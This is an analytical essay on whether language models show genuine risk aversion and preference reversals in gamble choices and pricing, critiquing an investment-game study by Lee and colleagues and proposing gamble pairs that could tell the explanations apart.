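If the reversals are genuine, they are evidence against a general aversion to variance, because a variance-averse model should also put a low price on the long shot. A model that used a rule such as "take the likelier win" only when choosing could still put higher prices on gambles with larger prizes.

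### How ties and noise can look like reversals

For a single pair, the smallest disagreement that the observed choices and prices allow is |c − v|. It averages 34.2% at the lowest reasoning settings and 27.1% at the highest. The experiment's author concludes that the disagreement is more than an artefact of pairing noisy answers at random. This is right if choices and prices are equally noisy, but prices could easily be noisier, and a model might also just be breaking ties.

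Here is how some simple hypothetical models would score on a pair with equal expected values (in percentages):

| Hypothetical model | Chooses the likelier win | Prices the likelier win higher | Total disagreement | Minimum disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses every time | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Breaks the tie towards the likelier win and prices both at EV | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Prefers the likelier win but sets noisy prices | 82 | 53 | 48 | 29 |
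| Always chooses the first gamble listed, usually prices the long shot higher | 50 | 20 | 50 | 30 |

The second model is risk-neutral and consistent. It gives both gambles the same price, which the method counts as half a vote for each. Its harmless habit of choosing the gamble more likely to win therefore appears as 50% disagreement between its choices and its prices. This could matter a good deal in practice, because the experiment counts prices within 25 cents of each other as equal.

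The third model has a stable preference for the likelier win. When two gambles are worth about the same, their prices are close, so a little noise can reverse their order. This model chooses the likelier win but prices the long shot higher 38.5% of the time, and does the opposite 9.5% of the time, almost exactly as in the experiment. The fourth model's rates are also close, at 40% and 10%. If a model always chose the first gamble, its choices would contradict its prices about half the time in the dominance checks too, so those checks make a pure position habit unlikely. Position could still decide the near-ties.

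At the highest reasoning settings, the averages would fit a hypothetical model that chooses the gamble more likely to win 93% of the time and prices it higher 73% of the time. That model would favor the likelier gamble in most answers to both kinds of question. Real answers must vary between pairs of gambles and between models, so none of these hypothetical models can fully explain the results. But the averages alone don't show that any model reversed its usual ranking.

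Research on people provides a stricter test. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reports that its subjects mostly chose low-risk lotteries but on average assigned higher certainty equivalents to high-risk ones. That conflicts with explanations based only on noise, such as Blavatskyy's (2009), which require the most common choice and the median valuation to favour the same lottery. Collins and James (2015) give noise a larger role, attributing preference reversals to random variation in choice combined with the way people have to respond. They also report that Cox and Grether (1996) reduced the number of reversals by replacing the usual individual pricing task with markets.

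For the language models, one could count the pairs in which a model chooses the gamble more likely to pay in most of the ten choices but gives the other a higher median price, leaving out ties in price. Noise around a single ranking should produce few such pairs.

It would also help to split the results by which gamble has the higher expected value. A model that prices gambles at their expected value but always chooses the likelier win is risk-neutral when it prices and risk-averse when it chooses. If its two prices always differ by more than 25 cents, it would reverse on every pair in which the long shot is worth more and on none in which the likelier gamble is worth more. A reversal on a pair of the second kind would be harder to explain, because the model would be putting the higher price on the gamble that is worth less.

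### Three gambles that lose ten per cent

In the task of Lee and colleagues, the model starts with $100 and can play up to 100 rounds of an investment game. Each round offers four options, shown here with their payoffs for every dollar invested:

| Option | Chance of payoff | Payoff | Average return | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest gamble | 10% | $9.00 | $0.90 | 7.29 |
| Middle gamble | 25% | $3.60 | $0.90 | 2.43 |
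| Least risky gamble | 50% | $1.80 | $0.90 | 0.81 |
| Safe exit | 100% | $1.00 | $1.00 | 0 |

The three gambles each lose an average of 10 cents per dollar, and their variance triples from one to the next. The safe exit loses nothing, so its expected value is higher than theirs. Anyone who maximizes expected value or dislikes risk should take it in the first round. Because the exit ends the game, a tendency to keep playing could also lead a model to avoid it.

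All three gambles have the same expected value per dollar staked only in the runs with two open-weight models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. In the menus for the four commercial models, only the riskiest and least risky gambles match. The stake was fixed in half of the games. In the other half, the model chose the stake, up to a limit, so the gambles' total expected losses could differ. A $10 stake loses $1 on average, and a $1 stake loses 10 cents.

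Lee and colleagues also varied the prompt. Half of the prompts told the model to set itself a target amount. These are the shares of decisions that went to the riskiest gamble (in percentages):

| Model | No target | With a target |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.1 | 93.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 20.5 | 28.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Lee and colleagues consider the shares for their two GPT models unreliable because many replies ended before the final decision, and the scoring program then counted the last option mentioned as the choice. The published shares without a target are 44.6% for GPT-4o mini and 35.8% for GPT-4.1 mini, but the share among complete GPT replies is only about 5%.

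If LLaMA had picked at random among the three gambles, it would have chosen each 33% of the time, compared with the 20.5% reported for the riskiest one. But decisions to leave the game may lower all three shares. In the games where LLaMA chose its own stake, 723 of its 2,064 decisions, or 35%, were safe exits. If the 20.5% is a share of all decisions, including exits, and exits were equally common in those games, LLaMA took the riskiest gamble about 32% of the times it gambled, which would be close to indifference.

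Gemma almost never took the riskiest gamble, but it kept gambling when a better and completely safe option was available. In the 800 games where it chose its own stake, only 786 of its 5,735 decisions were exits, so it gambled about six times per game. Neither a dislike of risk nor a taste for it explains both habits. Gemma may have treated playing the game as its task and then chosen gambles that it had a reasonable chance of winning.

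Gemini prefers the riskiest gamble, so the models in this older generation don't all lean towards lower variance or likelier wins. However, the menus list the riskiest gamble last for the commercial models and first for the open-weight models. Lee and colleagues don't vary the order for any one model, so Gemini may have been choosing the last option rather than the largest prize.

Lee and colleagues interpret shifts among the three gambles as changes in the preference for variance, because all three have the same expected value. But the chance of winning also differs, from 50% to 10%. A target can also give a model a reason to choose higher variance. If a model has $100, a target of $180 and $10 to invest in a last round, the riskiest gamble gives it a 10% chance of reaching the target, while the other two can't reach it. LLaMA's increase from 20.5% to 28.3% under a target could come from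 pursuing the target rather than a greater preference for variance.

### Pairs that would separate the explanations

Choices between gambles with one prize each can show whether a model prefers the safer option even when neither is certain, but they can't show whether it is responding to variance or to the chance of winning. Adding a possible loss can help separate these explanations. Suppose the first gamble offers an 80% chance of winning $20 and a 20% chance of losing $30, while the second offers a 50% chance of winning $20 and otherwise nothing. Both are worth $10 on average. The first wins more often but has a standard deviation of $20 instead of $10, so every risk-averse chooser would reject it. A model that consistently chose the first gamble, regardless of which was listed first, would be favouring the chance of winning over low variance. Choosing the second would be less informative,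 because the model could be avoiding either variance or losses in particular.

To test whether a model prefers certainty itself, researchers could ask it to choose first between a sure $240 and an 80% chance of $300, and then between a 50% chance of $240 and a 40% chance of $300. Halving both probabilities keeps the expected values equal and doesn't change how any expected-utility maximiser ranks the options. The $240 option still has the lower variance and the better chance of winning. If the model preferred the $240 only when it was certain, certainty would be the most likely reason. But halving the probabilities also halves the difference in expected utility, so noise could weaken the preference too. A switch to preferring the $300 option would therefore be stronger evidence than a weaker preference for the $240 option.
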